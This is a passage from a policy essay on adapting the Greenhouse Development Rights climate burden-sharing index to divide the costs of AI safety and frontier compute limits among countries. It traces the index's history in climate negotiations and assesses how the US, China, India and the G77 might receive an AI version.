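The United States would have a serious objection. Under an equal 40 percent cut it would lose 30 units of compute, worth $60 billion to $160 billion a year at the model's prices, and would also owe nearly half of the $10 billion bill. It would bear 75 percent of the lost compute, although its index share is only 48 percent. If forgone compute counts as a burden to be shared, other countries owe the United States compensation, which brings back the payments to American companies.

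The reply is that a country has no claim on others for giving up something that endangers them. Pupils don't owe a driver anything for the time lost by slowing down near their school. This reply applies to dangerous training runs but not to compute that would have served hospitals or sorted photographs. A treaty that relied on it should therefore limit frontier training narrowly and leave ordinary computing alone.

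Each government could choose how to raise the money for its payment. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on what consumers pay for a model's output, which each government would collect from users in its own country. If this tax were the only source of money for a global fund, poor countries would have to pay into the fund for using AI. But if each government paid only its index share into the fund, India would owe about $40 million and could spend the rest of its revenue from the tax at home.

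## How was the index received in climate talks, and would states accept an AI version?

Climate negotiators have known about the index since 2007, but no climate agreement has used it to set what a country owes. Campaigners and researchers still use it to judge whether national pledges are fair. An AI version would probably meet similar resistance, because the United States and China each have reason to reject the half of the index that would burden them most.

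### From a side event to a yardstick

Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha first presented their approach in December 2004, at a side event of the UN climate conference in Buenos Aires. Since 2002 they had also been working on a plan called Per Capita Plus, which tried to combine equal emission rights for every person with allowances for national circumstances. Baer and colleagues dropped that plan and launched the full framework in June 2006, then published its first full edition in November 2007 with support from the charity Christian Aid and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens.

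A few weeks later, governments met in Bali and agreed to negotiate a new climate deal by the end of 2009. Their plan called for "comparability of efforts" among developed countries, which an index could have supplied. But the plan dealt with developed and developing countries in separate paragraphs, keeping the division that the index was meant to replace.

Interest in the index peaked over the next year and a half. According to its own website, Greenhouse Development Rights, the project's side event at the Poznań conference in December 2008 included the head of Mexico's delegation and officials from Norway's finance ministry and the UN climate secretariat. The German Greens endorsed the framework in their programme for the 2009 European elections.

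South Africa came closest to officially supporting the index. At talks in Bonn in March 2009, it presented several options for dividing emission cuts, including a modified version of the index. But the options divided cuts only among developed countries, so they did not address what South Africa or China should owe.

The Copenhagen conference that December ended with an accord in which each country set its own target. Mexico had proposed a climate fund to which nearly all countries would contribute, under a formula based on emissions, population and GDP. Governments set up a Green Climate Fund in 2010 but made contributions voluntary.

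After Copenhagen, the index's supporters tried to get governments to agree on indicators of fairness first. Greenhouse Development Rights' *CAN effort-sharing discussion paper* (2011) describes an early paper in this effort, which the project's team wrote with Greenpeace, Oxfam, Christian Aid and others in the Climate Action Network, a worldwide alliance of campaign groups. By 2013 the alliance was asking governments to adopt an "equity reference framework" under the climate convention. Climate Action Network's *The Core Convention-Based Equity Indicators* proposed measuring five things: whether the world's total effort was adequate, how much help countries needed to adapt, and each country's responsibility, capability and development need.

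The alliance's approach was more flexible than the original index. For example, the alliance wanted a development threshold but noted that some analysts would base it on the Human Development Index (which includes health and education) instead of income. It argued that governments only needed to agree on a short list of indicators, not on the precise meaning of fairness. It also planned to publish its own reviews whether or not governments adopted the list.

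Governments did not adopt the index. At the Warsaw conference in late 2013, they agreed that each country would decide its own contribution, and the 2015 Paris Agreement followed that principle. Governments did ask each country to explain why its pledge was fair, which gave outsiders a claim to check.

The Climate Equity Reference Project checked the pledges against a range of fair shares, from a "high equity" setting to a "low equity" one. If a country falls short at both ends of the range, the choice of settings doesn't explain the shortfall. *Fair Shares*, a 2015 review by a large coalition of civil society groups, used this approach. It found that the United States and the European Union had each offered about a fifth of their fair share and Japan about a tenth, while China and India had met or exceeded theirs. Later reviews by the coalition covered compensation for climate damage (2019),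 the phasing out of fossil fuel extraction (2021) and public finance (2024).

Researchers have borrowed from the index too. In 2009, Shoibal Chakravarty and colleagues proposed national targets based on the emissions of the world's one billion highest emitters, wherever they live. The Greenhouse Development Rights project's website described their proposal as quite parallel to its own approach.

### Fair shares in court

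Courts have occasionally given this kind of research legal force, though not the index itself. *Towards a Methodology for Specifying States' Mitigation Obligations* (Ritz, 2022) examines the Urgenda case, in which the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions to at least 25 percent below 1990 levels by 2020. That figure was the low end of the 25 to 40 percent range that a 2007 report by the UN's climate panel gave for developed countries. The range summarised 16 studies of fair shares published from 2001 to 2006, before the index existed.

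The court relied partly on the Dutch government's earlier statements that the target was necessary, and found that the government had not given good enough reasons for abandoning it. It did not choose among theories of fairness. As of early 2022, Ritz knew of no other case in which a country's highest court had itself set a minimum emissions cut. Claimants in Germany and at the European Court of Human Rights have since relied on the Climate Action Tracker, which compares national pledges with many definitions of a fair share.

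This legal route is not yet available for AI. No government has endorsed a figure for its share of the cost of AI safety, so a court has no commitment to enforce.

### Why governments resisted

Rich countries objected mainly to how much they would owe. The index assigned the United States about a third of the global burden, and the European Union would have had to pay for large emissions cuts abroad. In 1997 the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The index did give China and India obligations, but the Senate would probably have found the American share too harmful to the economy. "If equity's in, we're out," the American envoy, Todd Stern, said, according to press reports from the 2011 Durban conference.

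Developing countries had a different complaint. The index would have ended their exemption from binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol in return for payments from northern countries. Baer and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that northern countries had mostly failed to deliver the money and technology they had promised since 1992. A negotiator for India could reasonably prefer keeping the existing exemption to relying on another promise of payment.

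China had even more to lose, because the 2008 projections showed its share nearly tripling between 2010 and 2030. Experts from both countries preferred to divide the carbon budget by equal cumulative emissions per person. Under that rule, China and India could claim unused emission rights instead of owing money.

Looking back in 2012, Baer called the framework one of the most widely known of the many burden-sharing proposals. He was probably right, but a proposal can be well known among specialists without having the support of governments. He still counted the end of the sharp division between developed and developing countries among its main features. Ending that division made the index fairer than a list of countries, but also harder for developing countries to accept.

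The Climate Equity Reference Project, a successor to the framework, has been more cautious. It describes its approach as more general than the original and emphasises conclusions that hold across many views of fairness, so it has in effect stopped asking governments to accept one set of numbers.

### A UN forum that cannot negotiate

Most governments now discuss AI at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations, including more than 60 ministers. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

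The Dialogue could not adopt a burden-sharing formula even if governments wanted one. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) explains that the UN designed the Dialogue for exchanging views, not drafting treaties. The UN also gave it no new money from the regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions.

In their speeches, governments also agreed more about AI's benefits than about its risks. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds that they disagreed over human rights and said little about where they might deal with AI's dangers to peace and security. It identifies universal access to AI as the one theme that could produce real commitments. A minimum level of access for poorer countries, paid for by richer ones, therefore has a much better chance of being accepted than a shared duty to pay for limits.

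### What the United States might accept

The Trump administration opposes the idea of a global AI regime. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the United States spoke against such efforts at the Security Council the day before the Dialogue's launch in September 2025. Five months later in New Delhi, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He also described climate and equity as "obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy, so a formula from the climate equity movement would start at a disadvantage.

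The administration remains open to some narrower cooperation. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that it was discussing joint work with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to physical infrastructure. But it had not decided how to proceed, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

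The United States would object more to the index's responsibility half, which accounts for almost four-fifths of its share in the main case. It might find the capacity half more acceptable, because China counts as able to pay under it.

The United States already offers poorer countries help with AI, though on its own terms. Kratsios said these countries face two extra barriers to using AI, a lack of money and a lack of technical skill. He announced new programmes at several American agencies to help the countries finance imports of American AI, and a branch of the Peace Corps to help them use it.

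An index would need a rule for how much of this to count. If the United States lent a country $100 million to buy American chips, at rates that saved the borrower $20 million, counting the full loan would let Washington meet much of its obligation by promoting its own exports. Rich countries already report aid loans by their "grant equivalent", which here would be $20 million, and the same rule would work for AI.

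### What China might accept

China presents itself as a developing country that helps other developing countries. In September 2025 it said it would no longer seek new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations, but it kept its developing-country status. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, China promised to help the Global South build AI infrastructure and skills. China Daily reported in May 2025 that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, supported developing countries' right to develop and use AI "on an equal footing".

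At the Geneva Dialogue, China's ambassador called for the UN to be the main channel for cooperation and said countries should be free to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). China is also building its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 signatories, according to Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026).

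China could endorse the responsibility term more easily than the United States could, especially if negotiators counted compute by who owns the chips, the measure that gives China the smallest share. China would resist the capacity term, which accounts for about two-thirds of its share in the main case and would class it as a rich country. It would probably also resist any inspection to count its foreign chips.

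Climate finance suggests a way around the question of status. In 2024 governments set a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", and encouraged developing countries to contribute voluntarily. China could likewise pay what the index assigns it and call the money South–South cooperation, without agreeing to the formula. But it could stop a voluntary payment more easily than a required one.

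### India and the Group of 77

The Group of 77 (G77) is a negotiating bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually speaks at the UN together with China. On climate, the G77 still invokes common but differentiated responsibilities. Its speech at the Geneva Dialogue, *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), does not mention the principle. In the speech, the bloc calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asks for training, computing capacity, technology transfer and voluntary financing.

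That last request is surprisingly modest, since the index would make contributions compulsory. In May 2026 the G77 had asked for "adequate, predictable and accessible" funds, and voluntary donations are rarely predictable. The group may have judged that the United States would never accept compulsory payments. It may also want to avoid the accompanying claim for compensation based on responsibility, which would require poorer countries to emphasise the dangers of frontier AI when many of them want more AI. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Nigeria's vice president told the UN in September, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

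The development threshold fits the group's demands well, as does charging the countries where frontier developers are based. Its members would be more divided over capacity, because Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore would pay far more per person under the index than most of the group's other members. Cai and Guan doubt that the Global South will act as a single bloc on AI. They expect looser cooperation on specific matters, such as affordable computing and open models, and recommend a multilateral fund for building capacity.

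It would be harder to persuade states to accept limits on compute than to accept payments. The G77 warned in its May statement that restrictions on the flow of technology could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. In September, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models. India could therefore support an index that divides costs, especially while its own share is so small, but it would almost certainly reject one that limits its future training runs.

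Some governments want controls on frontier AI. Jahangir and Hendrix describe a call by Finland and Norway in September 2026 for independent testing before release, common standards and perhaps an international institution. Norway said 22 leaders supported it at the launch. Most European countries have few or no frontier developers, so they would have good reason to give responsibility a large weight when the burdens were divided.

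### Fewer holders and a sharper rivalry

Most states have much less influence over frontier AI than the large developing countries had over the climate. Camelli and de Mooij cite a UN agency's finding that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI, and that more than 150 countries have no such data centres.

These countries still have some bargaining power. The Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa linked AI to their mineral resources at the UN in September. Poorer countries are also a large market. Kratsios said that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. A group of large importers could require contributions to a common fund in exchange for access to their markets, although each would be tempted to make a separate deal for cheaper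 services.

The rivalry between the United States and China is a more serious obstacle. Both governments expect a military advantage from AI, whereas emitting carbon dioxide gives a country none. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

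Trump and Xi did find some common ground. CBS News had reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that they agreed at their September summit to set up a channel for AI safety. After Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

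Neither agreement requires a government to pay anything or give up any compute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that thinks this way will not let an index determine how much compute it gives up, and it will hesitate to let a rival inspect the records needed to calculate responsibility.

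### A formula that states already accept

Governments can measure capacity without secret information, and they already use a similar measure to fund the UN. The UN divides its regular budget mainly by national income, with a reduction for countries whose average income is low. For 2025 to 2027, the United States' share is 22 percent, China's is about 20 percent and India's is about 1 percent. The scale ignores inequality within countries, and the American share would be higher without a cap. Still, China accepts a large assessment without giving up its status as a developing country.

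States may accept an obligation and still not pay it. The United States has often paid its UN dues late, and Nextgov reports that Trump has ordered withdrawals from several international bodies and funding cuts to others. A compulsory AI budget would face the same risk, and one government would owe about half of the money.

An AI version of the index could be useful before any government accepted it, as the climate index has been. For the $3 billion AI fund that the UN secretary-general wants, the main-case shares at market exchange rates would be about $1.55 billion for the United States, $390 million for the European Union, $360 million for China and $12 million for India. Civil society groups could publish these figures, along with results under other weights and measures of compute, and compare them with what each government pledges.
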